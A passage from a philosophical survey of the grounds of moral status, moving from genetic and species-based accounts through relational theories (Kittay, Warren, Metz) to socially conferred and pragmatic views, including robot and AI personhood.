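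On Liao's account, people with severe cognitive disabilities are rightholders if they have the genetic basis for moral agency but something prevents it from developing. For example, some genetic disorders cause amino acids to build up and poison the brain, and an early change of diet can often prevent the damage. Liao infers that these disorders interfere with the development of moral agency and leave its genetic basis intact. He makes a similar argument about anencephaly, which he attributes mainly to environmental causes such as a lack of folic acid. But his account also makes almost every human embryo a rightholder, so anyone who accepts it and wants to defend abortion has to argue that a woman may withdraw her body's support from a rightholder.

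Grau objects with the case of Betsy, a conscious child who will never be a moral agent because a parent's exposure to radiation gave her a genetic disorder. Her doctors first say that her genetic basis for moral agency is undamaged. Months later they discover that they mixed up her results with another child's and that Betsy lacks one of the relevant genes. Grau finds it absurd that her parents should now worry about her moral status, because she and the other child are equally intelligent and able to feel, and neither can become a moral agent.

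In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) replies that Betsy might have the same status on other grounds. He also argues against Grau with the case of Carin, whose missing gene might mean that she is not human. If it is absurd for Betsy's status to depend on a laboratory result, it seems equally absurd for Carin's. Grau could say that Carin is obviously human in the everyday sense, but Liao asks what that sense is. Carin's case is a serious problem for Grau, but it does not show that Liao is right, since both children's parents would be justified in thinking the missing gene irrelevant to their child's status.

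Grau's other main case is a cabbage into which scientists have integrated the genes for moral agency. The cabbage is damaged and will never feel or think anything. On Liao's account it is a rightholder, and other things being equal it should take priority over a great ape that lacks the genes. Liao answers that it would no longer be a cabbage, and that the case draws on people's doubts about anencephalic infants, because Grau describes an organism that is similarly damaged. He is right that "cabbage" would be the wrong name, but his account has to cover damaged organisms, since it is meant to explain the status of people who will never be moral agents.

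Grau thinks both cases go wrong because the genes are valuable only for what they normally produce. Liao replies that something valuable only as a means, such as water, can still be very important. But water is important because people need to drink it, and this does not make wasting it wrong for the water's own sake. Betsy's genes and the cabbage's are not even useful, because they will never produce moral agency. Liao declines to give an independent argument for his account and suspects that nobody can defend any account of rightholding without circularity. He may be right, but few people need an argument to see why being able to suffer would matter, and it is much less obvious why having these genes would.

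Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Surovell argue that severely disabled humans have full moral status because they *could have had* typical human mental capacities, whereas a dog could have had them only in very different circumstances. This view fits the idea that disability is bad luck. But it is hard to say when someone with a genetic disability could have had those capacities, and gene editing might one day mean that a dog could have had them too. David DeGrazia also asks why bad luck should raise anyone's moral status.

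The table shows which beings have full moral status under each of the four main proposals. Some entries extend a proposal to cases that its defenders did not discuss.

| Ground of full moral status | How the proposal relies on psychology | Disabled Martian | Disabled Superchimp from a separate species | Anencephalic infant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | Not at all, although human minds help to explain its appeal | No | No | Yes |
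| Belonging to a rational species | Through the capacities typical of the species | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having a rational nature | Through the capacities that beings of this nature normally develop | Yes | Yes, if Superchimps have a rational nature | Yes |
| Having the genetic basis for moral agency | Through the capacity that the genes normally produce | Yes, if it has an equivalent physical basis | Yes, if it has the basis | Yes, in nearly all cases |

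The last column is a problem for these proposals if, as some people think, an anencephalic infant lacks full moral status. McMahan argues that if killing this infant is seriously wrong, so is killing an animal that has no capacity for consciousness, which he finds unacceptable. Defenders of the proposals will reject that inference because it assumes that being human makes no difference. A better objection is that other people's interests can explain much of our reluctance to harm the infant. Cochrane says that even if permanently unconscious humans had no rights, others could not treat them however they liked, because their families and the wider society would still have claims. If this explains why it would be wrong to use the infant's body as a mere resource, we do not also need to suppose that the infant has full moral status.

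One could exclude the infant by requiring a human being to have some capacity to learn, as Warren Quinn did. Many people want this result, but getting it this way adds a psychological requirement. The original difficulty also remains, because a dog can learn too, and only biology would explain why the disabled child has a higher status than the dog.

### Getting status from capacities one lacks

The central objection to all four proposals is that they give a being moral status because of capacities it does not have. Being human, or having certain genes, seems important because humans typically reason and the genes typically lead to moral agency. A severely disabled child may never reason or become a moral agent. McMahan defends *moral individualism*, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics and not on what is normal for its group. In *Our Fellow Creatures*,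 McMahan (2005) concludes that appeals to human nature give us no reason to let people treat animals worse than humans whose capacities and potential are no higher.

James Rachels similarly argued that it would be silly to refuse a university place to a chimpanzee that had learned to read and write because chimpanzees typically cannot read. The example shows that a group's limitations should not always count against an exceptional member. But a group's abilities might still count in favour of a member who lacks them, which is what defenders of the disabled child's status need to be true.

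The best reply from defenders of the species view is that being human makes a difference to the child herself. Never being able to talk is a misfortune for a child but not for a dog, because dogs do not need to talk. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall says that we treat severely disabled people as fully human partly because anyone could have suffered as they have. Two beings with the same mental capacities can therefore be in very different situations, much as biocentrists judge how well an oak is doing by the normal life of an oak. If so, we can learn something about the child from the species norm, and not just about other people.

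This is plausible, though McMahan questions why lacking these capacities from birth should be a misfortune only for a human. Misfortune also seems to be the wrong kind of reason for higher moral status. It may give the child a stronger claim to treatment that could help her talk. But if her disability is incurable, we still need to know why it would be worse to experiment on her than on a dog that would suffer just as much. An anencephalic infant is an even harder case, because its condition gives us a reason to do something for its sake only if it already has moral status.

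Mulhall and Cora Diamond go further and deny that anyone has to derive the child's status from other facts, such as facts about reasoning. They think that when people learn what a human being is, they also learn how to treat one. For example, they learn that human beings have names, and that nobody eats them even after they die. So, on their view, anyone who recognises the child as a human being already recognises that she has a claim on us.

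Diamond's approach describes many people's thinking better than a theory about genes does. But a concept can include a moral demand that nobody ought to accept, as the concept of a noble did in societies that thought birth entitled some people to more respect. Diamond would answer that we can criticise one of our practices by showing that it conflicts with others, without appealing to a standard outside all of them. That may be enough to reject hereditary privilege. It is less helpful with embryos, since people who share Diamond's approach disagree about whether an early embryo is a human being. It is also unclear whether the approach would require a Martian to respect a human child.

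### Solidarity with other humans

Humans might instead have a reason to protect one another just because they belong to the same species. In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that favouring humans need not resemble racism. When someone gives a person's race or sex as a reason for treating her differently, we can ask, "What's that got to do with it?" Williams thought that "it's a human being" needs no such explanation. He added that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank beings, so humans can only judge by human concerns. On this view, even the high value philosophers place on rationality is a human judgement.

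Julian Savulescu replies that "he's white" may seem just as compelling to a white supremacist. Williams can answer that racists usually try to support their views with claims about the intelligence or character of other races, as if they knew that race alone was not enough. People also appeal to shared humanity when they argue against racism. These points show that racism and favouring humans work differently in practice, but not that favouring humans is justified, since people might find it easier to notice a prejudice when its victims can object.

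McMahan doubts that the human species is the kind of group that can support such loyalty. People take pride in their nation partly because it distinguishes them from others, but hardly anyone takes pride in not being a rabbit. Williams thought this might be because humans have never met another species that "can answer back". If Martians arrived with their own history and principles, people might quickly come to care about being human. That seems likely, but a war with the Martians would have much the same effect, and people can become loyal to a group for bad reasons.

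Robert Nozick generalized the idea, suggesting that members of any species may give one another more weight than they give outsiders, so that lions, if they were moral agents, could put other lions first. This principle does not imply that humans are superior, and it applies equally to humans and Martians. But a Martian may then have no reason of this kind to protect a disabled human child. If the Martian should leave her alone because her parents love her, it would be acting for the parents' sake. Moral status gives every moral agent a reason to act for a being's own sake, so species solidarity cannot give the child full moral status, however strong a reason it gives other humans.

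Even if animals and disabled people had the same moral status, solidarity might still justify humans in treating them differently in some ways. A firefighter who can rescue either a disabled child or a dog could save the child because she is human, much as a father may save his own daughter before a stranger's. But a father may not perform painful experiments on a stranger's child to cure his daughter. If loyalty to one's species has similar limits, it can help explain why we should rescue the child first, but not why scientists may perform experiments on a chimpanzee that they may never perform on her.

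## Relationships and community as grounds of moral status

Several philosophers think that close relationships, such as a child's with her mother or a cat's with the household that feeds it, help determine how much a being matters, and not just what the others in the relationship owe it. These ties are much closer than membership in the human species, which is a large and impersonal group. Loyalty to the species also gives a Martian no reason to spare a human child. If these philosophers are right, a severely disabled child could have a higher moral status than a dog for reasons other than her genes or what other humans can do.

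### Reasons for relatives and reasons for everyone

A father has obligations to his daughter that a neighbor does not have. Philosophers call the reasons that come from his relationship with her *agent-relative*. They call impartial reasons, such as everyone's reason not to hurt her, *agent-neutral*, and moral status consists of reasons of this kind.

This leads to the *impartiality objection*, which McMahan has pressed against relational accounts. A relationship seems to give reasons only to the people in it, so it can explain why the father must protect the girl but not why a stranger must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such accounts describe what particular agents owe to a being rather than its moral status. Elizabeth Anderson's theory of animal rights illustrates the difficulty. She thinks an animal can have rights against people only if the animal and those people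 can adjust to one another. Rats and most people cannot, so a rat has no right to have most people spare its life, though it might acquire one against somebody who keeps rats. Her theory doesn't explain how much a rat matters, even if it correctly describes what different people owe to rats.

A relational account also has to show that our reasons to treat a being well are for that being's own sake. Everyone has a reason not to throw a widow's wedding ring into the sea, but that reason is for the widow's sake, so it doesn't give the ring moral status.

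### Whether only intrinsic properties count

McMahan's objection assumes that only *intrinsic* properties, which a being has regardless of its surroundings and relations, can give everyone a reason to treat it in a certain way. Delon (2015) argues in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* that this assumption is false. He notes that people name pet mice, look after laboratory mice carefully before killing them, and get rid of the mice in their kitchens, although all these animals may have the same mental capacities. Delon does not defend everything people do to mice, but he denies that relational differences are always irrelevant. Consistency requires that a moral difference between two animals rest on some other difference between them, but that other difference need not be intrinsic.

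Vulnerability is one relational difference, since how easily an animal comes to harm depends partly on where it is and who looks after it, much as an object's weight depends on which planet it is on. People have bred farm animals to depend on them, and Delon thinks we therefore owe these animals protection for their own sake.

He also appeals to reasonable partiality. A woman may care more for her own cat than for other cats, and her neighbours do not share her reason for doing so. But they have a reason not to interfere with her care for it. If she neglects the cat, anyone can see that she has wronged it, and anyone has a reason to try to stop her.

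These cases show that relational facts can give everyone a reason to act for a being's own sake, so McMahan's assumption is too strong, but they do not show that relationships confer moral status. A man who falls into a river has a claim to help that people on the bank do not have, but falling in did not raise his status. Delon would describe some such differences as differences in status, because he uses the word for all the obligations that others owe to a being. It seems clearer to say that the man has the same status as before and a more urgent need. Delon also thinks that only things with needs, interests or well-being can have moral status, so his argument is about what people owe to beings that already matter.

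### Being some mother's child

Eva Kittay makes the bolder claim that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, however limited the child's mind. She often cites the saying that everyone is some mother's child, which applies to a severely disabled girl as much as to anyone else. In her view, keeping a pet is not the same as being a parent, so a dog does not gain full status from its owner's love.

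The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it unclear how Kittay would answer the impartiality objection. She could point out that a Martian can learn that the girl is someone's child as easily as a neighbour can, so the relationship could give both of them a reason to leave her alone. But she would then have to explain why the Martian should care about this fact. If the Martian should leave the girl alone because her mother loves her, the Martian would be acting for the mother's sake. If the Martian should do so because the girl needs care and can suffer without it, her need explains the reason, and a puppy has similar needs.

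Bonnie Steinbock, who writes about the ethics of abortion and reproduction, gives relationships a smaller role. She holds that an infant has some moral status because it is conscious, and that being someone's child strengthens that status. This explains why even an unrelated stranger must not hurt the infant. But dogs are conscious too, so the infant's higher status must come from the relationship. The impartiality objection therefore still applies to this additional status, which is the hardest part of the infant's status to explain.

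Both views have trouble with an infant nobody cares for. Suppose a woman gives birth alone in a forest and dies, and a hiker who knows nothing about her finds the baby. The hiker obviously ought to help. If being someone's child means that somebody has loved or looked after you, this baby may not be anyone's child, in which case Kittay's theory gives it no status. If it only means that somebody gave birth to you, the baby qualifies, but so does every puppy. To exclude puppies, Kittay would have to add that the mother must be human, and her view would then be hard to distinguish from one based on species.

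She could reply that somebody *ought* to have cared for the baby. That is true, but the natural explanation is that the baby already has a claim to care, and the relationship was supposed to explain that claim.

### Warren's several grounds

Mary Anne Warren, an American philosopher best known for her work on abortion, thought that no single property settles the moral status of everything. She applied this idea to newborn babies in *The Moral Significance of Birth* (Warren, 1989). A baby just after birth has nearly the same capacities as a fetus just before it, yet many people who accept some late abortions are horrified by infanticide. Warren replied that a baby enters the social world at birth, where other people begin to know it and respond to it as an individual.

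Her other main argument is about pregnant women. People can protect a newborn, but not a fetus, without controlling anyone else's body. In 1987 a hospital in Washington obtained a court order for a Caesarean section on Angie Carder, who was dying of cancer. She, her family and her doctors all opposed the operation, and she and the baby both died soon afterward. Her argument about pregnant women gives the law a powerful reason to draw a line at birth, but it concerns the woman's rights and does little to show how much the baby matters.

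Warren says only that it is appropriate to treat newborns *as if* they had a stronger right to life than a fetus. Several of her reasons, such as the wishes of people who want to adopt, do not concern the baby's own interests. She accepts that infanticide may be the least tragic choice where poverty and oppression leave no better option. In a thesis on the moral status of babies, Porter argues that neither of the two most plausible relational accounts shows that birth is morally significant in this way.

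Warren also retells the anthropologist Margaret Mead's report that when a child was born among the Arapesh of Papua New Guinea, the father called out "Wash it" or "Do not wash it", and the family left an unwashed child to die. The unwashed children Mead describes were girls in families that already had several daughters. If acceptance by a community conferred moral status, an unwashed girl would have had less of it than her sisters, although she could feel cold and hunger just as they could. It is much easier to believe that the family wronged her by leaving her to die.

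In her later book on moral status, Warren (1997) set out seven principles. Life, sentience and moral agency each count, and human beings who can feel but are not moral agents have the same rights as those who are. The baby in the forest therefore has these rights because it is human and sentient, not because of any relationship. Relationships matter more for animals. Under the sixth principle, animals that belong to mixed communities of humans and animals have a stronger status than their own capacities would give them. Under the seventh, moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status, as far as this is feasible and morally permissible.

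Warren can answer the impartiality objection with her seventh principle. If a family treats its cat as a member, strangers ought to respect that. But this looks like a reason to respect the family rather than the cat, just as hikers should keep off a sacred mountain out of respect for the people who worship it.

*Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status* (Lovering, 2004) raises a similar problem for another of Warren's arguments. She defends full moral status partly on the pragmatic ground that few people could live well without it. Lovering objects that this conflicts with her definition of moral status, on which the needs of a being with that status matter in their own right. He adds that a racist could say that white people would flourish if they alone had full status. Lovering considers the reply that social considerations never override the rights people have as moral agents. Warren can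 use it to answer the racist, but it does not remove the conflict with her definition.

### A pet and a stray

Two sister cats are equally healthy and have the same mental capacities, but one lives with a family and the other behind a restaurant. On Warren's view, the pet has the higher status. If a driver cannot avoid hitting one of them, the family's grief is a good reason to spare the pet. To test whether the pet itself matters more, we must suppose that the family will never learn what happened and that both cats would otherwise live equally long and pleasant lives. It is then hard to see why the driver should prefer to hit the stray.

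Delon's two considerations can favour different animals here. The neighbours have a reason to support the family's care for the pet, but the stray may be more vulnerable because nobody will take it to a vet.

*How to Recognize Animals' Vulnerability* (Huth, 2020) discusses a similar comparison between a drowning puppy and a drowning wild animal. Huth finds it plausible that someone who comes across a drowning wood mouse and could easily rescue it ought to, just as they ought to rescue the puppy. But he can hardly imagine a society that gave pigeons, rats and wild animals the same care as pets. He is probably right, but this concerns how a society should organise its care. A city may run an ambulance service for its own residents without implying that people elsewhere matter less.

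### The capacity for communal relationships

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, bases moral status on the relationships a being *could* have. He defends this theory against its critics in a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023). The theory draws on three ideas common in sub-Saharan philosophy: that human beings have dignity, that living in community has great value, and that beings form a hierarchy. Traditional accounts explain the hierarchy by a vital force that comes from God. Metz leaves this force out because he wants a theory that people in other traditions could accept.

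A communal relationship in his sense has two parts. *Identity* means thinking of oneself and another as "we" and cooperating to support the other's goals. *Solidarity* means helping the other to live well, out of sympathy and for the other's own sake. In *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, Coates illustrates why both are necessary. A good family has both, but employees of a company may work together as "we" without caring how one another's lives go, and a philanthropist may care about people without any sense of belonging with them.

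A being can take part in such a relationship as a *subject*, by relating to others in this way, or as an *object*, when others relate to it. On this basis Metz distinguishes three levels:

- Beings that can be both subjects and objects, such as nearly all adult humans, have full moral status.
- Beings that can only be objects, such as dogs, cows and mice, have partial status.
- Beings that can be neither, such as rocks, shrubs and mosquitoes, have none.

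When urgent interests conflict, those of beings with full status come first. A person may kill a pig if that is the only way to avoid starving, but not merely because they like the taste of pork.

Coates explains that Metz bases moral status on a capacity for communal relationships because of people like Robinson Crusoe, who has no such relationships while alone on his island but obviously still matters. A being has this capacity if it could by its nature enter into such relationships with *characteristic* human beings, setting aside accidents such as a shipwreck. The baby in the forest has it because an ordinary person could feel a bond with the baby and care for it. The baby therefore had moral status before the hiker arrived, and would have had it if nobody had ever come. The pet and the stray also have the same status, because people could commune equally well with either.

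Metz's theory does better than Kittay's against the impartiality objection too. A misanthrope who could never feel affection for a baby has the same duties to it as everyone else, because the baby's status depends on what typical humans can do. But moral status still depends on humans. Motsamai Molefe, one of Metz's critics, imagines that humanity has died out and Martians live on Earth alongside the surviving animals. He thinks the Martians and many of the animals would still have moral status. Metz accepts the point and says that his theory covers only the duties of human agents. His practical reason is that humans may be the only moral agents we ever deal with. He also thinks that the meaning of moral words depends partly on what a community of speakers has applied them to, so nobody can settle what beings with another language and history would owe to one another.

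This is a limitation if moral status gives a reason to every moral agent. The theory could grant moral status to any being that can commune with some moral agent, human or not. But it would still need to explain why the human ability to bond with human babies should matter to a Martian who could not bond with them.

Metz also says that if we cannot affect intelligent beings in another galaxy at all, we owe them nothing, and they therefore lack moral status in relation to us, though they may have dignity. This is in tension with the treatment of Crusoe, since living far away seems as accidental as being shipwrecked. He could say instead that these beings have moral status but that it does not require us to do anything.

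The theory departs furthest from common opinion on severe disability. Humans who can never be subjects of a communal relationship have only partial status, so a hospital that can save only one of two patients should choose one who can relate to others over one who has no awareness of other people. Metz still ranks patients without this awareness above animals, because characteristic humans are much more able to commune with them. His evidence is that people commune with these patients more often and more intensely, and that the patients' nature is closer to ours. Many people would accept this ranking, but the reason for it is doubtful. People bond more easily with puppies than with piglets, and that seems to be a fact about people rather than about how much a piglet matters. Coates says that only large differences in the capacity count, but a large difference in how lovable we find two beings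 seems no more relevant than a small one.

### Whether the theory also covers plants and rivers

Coates accepts the general theory for the sake of argument and asks why it does not cover shrubs. Metz's reason is that solidarity requires a being with a welfare, which he understands in terms of quality of life. He allows that people can also help others become good members of their kind, as when a mother helps her son become a better person, but he counts this as solidarity only if the being also has a welfare. Otherwise, he fears, knives and cancers would have moral status, since there are good and bad examples of each.

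Coates argues that this extra condition is unnecessary because the theory already excludes cancers and knives. Ordinary people are psychologically unable to feel solidarity with a cancer. A collector may care about a knife's sharpness for its own sake, but he does not think of himself and the knife as "we".

The condition might instead follow from the nature of friendship, since it seems impossible to be friends with something that has no quality of life. But Metz uses "friendship" only as an approximate translation of a relationship that African writers describe. Coates points out that many of those writers, including several whom Kevin Behrens surveys, say that people live in community with plants, soil and rivers, and it would be odd to claim that they misunderstand their own idea.

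Coates then gives evidence that ordinary people can enter into such relationships: some say that they do, and there are plausible explanations of how. People who understand how much they depend on the rest of nature may come to feel that they belong with it. The ecological philosopher J. Baird Callicott thinks that learning about evolution and ecology triggers the sympathy that humans evolved to feel for members of their own group. Someone who patiently observes a single plant, as Taylor describes, may begin to care about how it fares. If these relationships are possible, Metz's theory gives some moral status to plants and a lower status to the lifeless parts of nature on which organisms depend.

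Coates admits that anyone who finds this result implausible may count it against the theory, because Metz defends the theory largely by its fit with common intuitions. One could restrict the theory to friendship in the ordinary sense, but it would then no longer describe the relationship found in the African literature.

The argument against Metz's condition is persuasive, but it makes another weakness of the theory easier to see. Sailors sometimes call themselves and their ship "we", grieve when it sinks, and look after it with more devotion than its usefulness explains. If sailors are characteristic human beings, a ship seems to qualify for moral status on the same evidence as a river does. Coates could reply that the sailors' feelings are really about one another, or that a ship has no good for anyone to promote. To make the second reply, Coates would have to explain why an oak's good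 counts and a ship's does not, a problem biocentrists already had with toasters. Evidence that people can care about a thing for its own sake doesn't show that the thing has a good of its own.

### Learning to be a person

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum use relationships in another way. They compare a baby to a beginner at the piano who slowly picks out single notes. Because the beginner is trying to master the instrument, they count this as incomplete playing rather than bad playing. Similarly, when a father plays a game of trading smiles with his baby, he is bringing up someone who will one day follow rules and act on reasons, so they say the baby is already doing these things incompletely. If the full capacity to reason gives a being a high moral status, they argue, an incomplete form of that capacity should raise its status too.

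This works only if the father's aim is reasonable and the baby's activities are a feasible way of pursuing it. Both conditions are harder to meet if the child will never be able to reason. Jaworska and Tannenbaum answer that caring for someone includes wanting them to flourish, and that a human being's flourishing includes reasoning. A father who knows that his daughter will never reason can still use this ideal to decide what to teach her next, such as taking turns. A dog can flourish without reasoning, so its owner has no such ideal, even if the dog can play the same game.

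The child has her status because of what she can do, not because anyone is bringing her up. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares this with the capacity to play squash, which a player has even when nobody is available for a game. Likewise, the baby in the forest has its capacity even though nobody has ever smiled at it, and a Martian has as much reason to respect it as the hiker does. This answers the impartiality objection well, but the entry concedes that an incomplete capacity may not be enough for full moral status.

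Timmerman and Fischer (2019) reject the theory in *The Problem with Person‐Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*. They point out that it needs an account of flourishing, which will refer either to what is normal for a species or to the individual's own potential, and both options look troublesome. If the species sets the standard, the disabled Superchimp again outranks an equally able chimpanzee, because only the Superchimp needs to reason in order to flourish. If the individual's own potential sets the standard, a child whose genes prevent her from ever reasoning may have no more claim than a dog.

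The table shows how the main accounts treat the two test cases. Some entries extend an account to a case its defender did not discuss.

| Account | Baby nobody cares for | Loved cat and identical stray |
|---|---|---|
| Kittay | Full status only if having been born to someone is enough | Same status |
| Steinbock | Some status as a conscious being, strengthened only if being born to someone is enough | Same status |
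| Warren | The same rights as moral agents, as a sentient human | The loved cat has more |
| Metz | At least partial status, because people could care for it | Same status |
| Jaworska and Tannenbaum | Higher status than a dog | Same status |

### Whether other people's minds make a ground psychological

Jaworska and Tannenbaum's ground for moral status is psychological. To qualify, a baby must be able to notice a smile and return it, which an infant born without the higher brain cannot do. On their view, two beings with similar abilities can still differ in status, because the abilities count as incomplete reasoning in one and not in the other. But the theory gives no basis for the moral status of a being with no mental abilities.

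Kittay's ground for moral status, being somebody's child, is non-psychological because even a child who will never be conscious meets it. Coates's version of Metz's theory also has a non-psychological ground, since it allows a river to have moral status without a mind. Metz's own version is partly psychological. It bases moral status on whether people can commune with a being, which is partly a fact about people, but Metz also requires the being to have a quality of life, which excludes anything without a mind. Steinbock's view is also partly psychological, because the relationship only strengthens a status that begins with consciousness.

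For Kittay and Coates, a being's moral status depends on what other people feel or can feel, not on the being's own mind, so their grounds are non-psychological in the sense at issue. The dependence on other people would matter if the question were whether anything would have moral status in a world that had never contained minds. Taylor thinks oaks have inherent worth whether or not anyone is there to respect it, whereas a theory based on communion with humans gives them status only by reference to humans.

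A husband visits his wife every day, although she will never regain consciousness. He brushes her hair for her sake, and a defender of relational grounds can say that the nurses should treat her gently for the same reason. But the nurses may instead have a reason to be gentle because of what the visits mean to him, or because of what she wanted before she lost consciousness. To test whether she matters now because of the relationship, we would have to suppose that she had never been conscious and that he would never know how the nurses treated her. If the nurses would still wrong her by being rough, his love alone does not explain why, because he could be just as devoted to a ship, and rough handling would not wrong a ship.

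## Moral status as something social practice confers

Theories that base moral status on relationships still hold that a being has this status because of some fact about it, such as having a mother or being able to join a community. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, think that philosophers should stop looking for such facts. In their view, people first respond to a thing in ways that their language and culture have prepared, and only afterwards pick out properties that seem to justify the response. They hold that moral status results from these responses.

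Defenders of this view use robots as their main example. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, describes elderly people who look after Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal. They stroke it and talk to it as they would to a pet or a baby, although people with robot pets usually know that they own a machine. Anyone who thinks Paro's status depends on whether it can suffer has to call this behaviour a mistake. Coeckelbergh replies that "machine" is only one way the robot can appear to people, and that nobody can establish in advance that it is the correct one.

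Coeckelbergh also warns against simply replacing properties with relations. If being somebody's companion became the new test of moral status, philosophers would again have to find out whether a particular robot passed it and why passing it mattered. Kittay and Metz offer tests of this sort, but Coeckelbergh would rather study what allows a robot or a pig to appear as someone who matters.

Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's face makes a demand on me before I know anything about that person's nature. Levinas had human beings in mind and was unsure whether a snake could have a face. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*, argue that a particular animal can make the same demand, and that words and places affect whether it does. For example, farming families often forbid children to name animals that will be slaughtered, and English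 speakers call the meat of a pig "pork". Coeckelbergh and Gunkel thought that the Indian government changed dolphins' moral standing by declaring them "non-human persons".

### Three doubts about properties

They oppose this argument: any being with a certain property has moral status, this being has the property, and so it has moral status. Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can know either premise.

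He asks how philosophers know which property matters, since there is no "Book of Values" to look it up in. Singer chose the capacity to suffer, while Tom Regan, the American animal rights philosopher, chose being the "subject of a life", which means having beliefs, desires and a welfare that matters to oneself. These properties are also hard to define. People disagree about whether a lobster that makes a noise in boiling water is suffering or showing a reflex, and about how complex a nervous system has to be for that distinction to be meaningful.

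Disagreement of this kind shows that people are unsure what grounds moral status, but it doesn't show that nothing does. Coeckelbergh has a more ambitious reason for his doubt: he rejects the idea that moral facts exist separately from human practices. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that properties are irrelevant. A legislature made it illegal to sell spoiled meat, but a particular sale is illegal because the meat is spoiled. Similarly, human beings might have invented morality, and a dog's pain might still be the reason not to kick it.

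The next doubt concerns the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another being's suffering directly, so people infer it from behaviour and knowledge of bodies and brains. Coeckelbergh thinks the problem disappears once we start from relations, because someone who lives with an animal or a robot already knows it in a practical way. But nurses can care for an unresponsive patient for years without knowing that she is conscious. If a brain scan then reveals her awareness, we would naturally say that she was aware all along and that others may have been failing her. If moral status depended on how she appeared to the people around her, the scan would have raised her status rather than revealed it.

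The philosopher John Danaher draws a more cautious conclusion from the same problem. He proposes that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, we should treat it as having the same status. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, objects that good evidence for a claim does not make it true, and that an engineer could design a robot specifically to produce that evidence. Danaher can still reply that behaviour is the best evidence anyone will ever have. His proposal would then be about how to detect moral status, and it would be compatible with the view that only minds ground it.

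The doubt about power is harder to answer. Whoever chooses the criterion decides who counts, and the people choosing have usually included themselves. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel recall that Odysseus, on his return from Troy, hanged a dozen slave girls he suspected of misbehaving. His society regarded them as property, so the question of whether he had wronged them did not arise. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think Singer and Regan also use human beings as the standard, because both start from human experience and ask which animals are sufficiently like us.

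This is a good reason to distrust any criterion that happens to suit the people who propose it. But sentience does not particularly suit its proponents, since taking it seriously would require most people to change what they eat. Starting from human suffering is also less suspicious than it sounds, because it is the suffering people know best. The method may lead them to overlook other things that matter, but they can correct that by improving the list. People also exercise power when they respond to others without any criterion. A master who gives one slave a name and sells another, for example, is responding to each of them individually. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel see part of this difficulty when they ask how a deliberate change in our relations with animals would differ from the usual paternalism, in which a privileged few decide for everyone else.

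### Whether the response comes first

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh claim that moral responses come before properties. As a description of how people think, this is often right. A father who hears his baby scream does not reason from premises about pain. The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts this much but points out that mental properties may still help determine which response is appropriate. The father picks up the baby without making an inference, but the baby's distress still makes it right to do so.

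Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that how we relate to a thing depends on its properties. For example, nobody cuddles a robot arm in a car factory. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to abolish properties. They say that properties matter as they appear to us within social life, since nobody has access to what a thing is in itself. But if we lack that access, we lack it for everything, including social relations and the practices of other cultures, so this gives no reason to prefer relations to properties. The case of the unresponsive patient also shows that ordinary investigation can correct an appearance, whatever one thinks about things in themselves.

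### Pencils, slaves and moral mistakes

Müller reduces the view to the principle that if people feel responsible for something, it has moral status. He is fond of nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care, so the principle would imply that his pencils have moral status. It makes no difference if he reflects on this feeling and endorses it, or if he belongs to a society of pencil-worshippers. Outsiders should respect that society's customs, but they need not conclude that pencils matter for their own sake. Nor should they conclude that red-haired women don't matter just because another society thinks they don't. If a community's response settles what has moral status, the community cannot respond wrongly or make moral progress.

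Müller says it is wrong to trample on somebody's pencils or teddy bear because such objects have a *derived* moral status, which comes from the person who cares about them. On this view, throwing away a resident's Paro would wrong the resident. This accounts for most of what seems right in Coeckelbergh's example without supposing that anyone can wrong the robot.

The principle is cruder than anything Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold, and they have several replies. One is that moral status does not depend on what an individual feels. Once a community has established it, it is a social fact that members have to take into account, and the community's language limits what anyone can sensibly claim. This reply answers the case of the lone pencil-lover but not that of Odysseus's slaves, because slavery was also a stable social fact and the language of the time supported it.

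They do better when they appeal to the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, for whom relativism means that people have to establish standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. This could be developed into a test for social practices. Odysseus's standards would fail it because the slave girls had no part in setting them, and we can reach that verdict without a theory of consciousness. But pencils had no part in setting our standards, and that is not a defect. The obvious difference is that the girls had a view about what happened to them. An account of fair cooperation therefore has to specify who is entitled to take part or be represented, and it is hard to do this without mentioning minds.

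Levinas suggests another answer. If the face of the other makes its demand before anyone decides anything, then the girls made a demand on Odysseus and he failed to meet it. This explains moral error very well by giving up the idea that the response confers the status, since the girls had a claim even though nobody in the household acknowledged it. Something must then explain why they had a claim and the rope did not. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel refuse to treat having a face as one more property, and they quote the philosopher Matthew Calarco, who concludes that anything might take on a face and that we should stay open to this possibility. That is a useful warning against complacency, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose whether to save a robot or a child from a fire.

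Perhaps the view is best understood as an account of how people come to see, or fail to see, that others matter. Some of what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel write supports this reading. They deny that their analysis of farming directly implies that farmers should treat pigs more personally, and Coeckelbergh allows that some ascriptions of moral status are better than others. On this reading, they explain why workers in an industrial slaughterhouse rarely bond with the animals, and a sentientist can fully accept their explanation.

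On the stronger reading, social practice creates moral status. The status is then grounded in what others do, so its ground is non-psychological in the sense used here, and it could extend to rivers and toasters as easily as to dogs. This reading also faces the impartiality objection, since it is unclear why a practice should bind a Martian who has no part in it.

### Personhood assigned for a purpose

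Some researchers accept that communities confer status and ask which status it would be useful to confer. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for various reasons, especially to solve practical problems. They think a society can assign some of these without the others. For example, it could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

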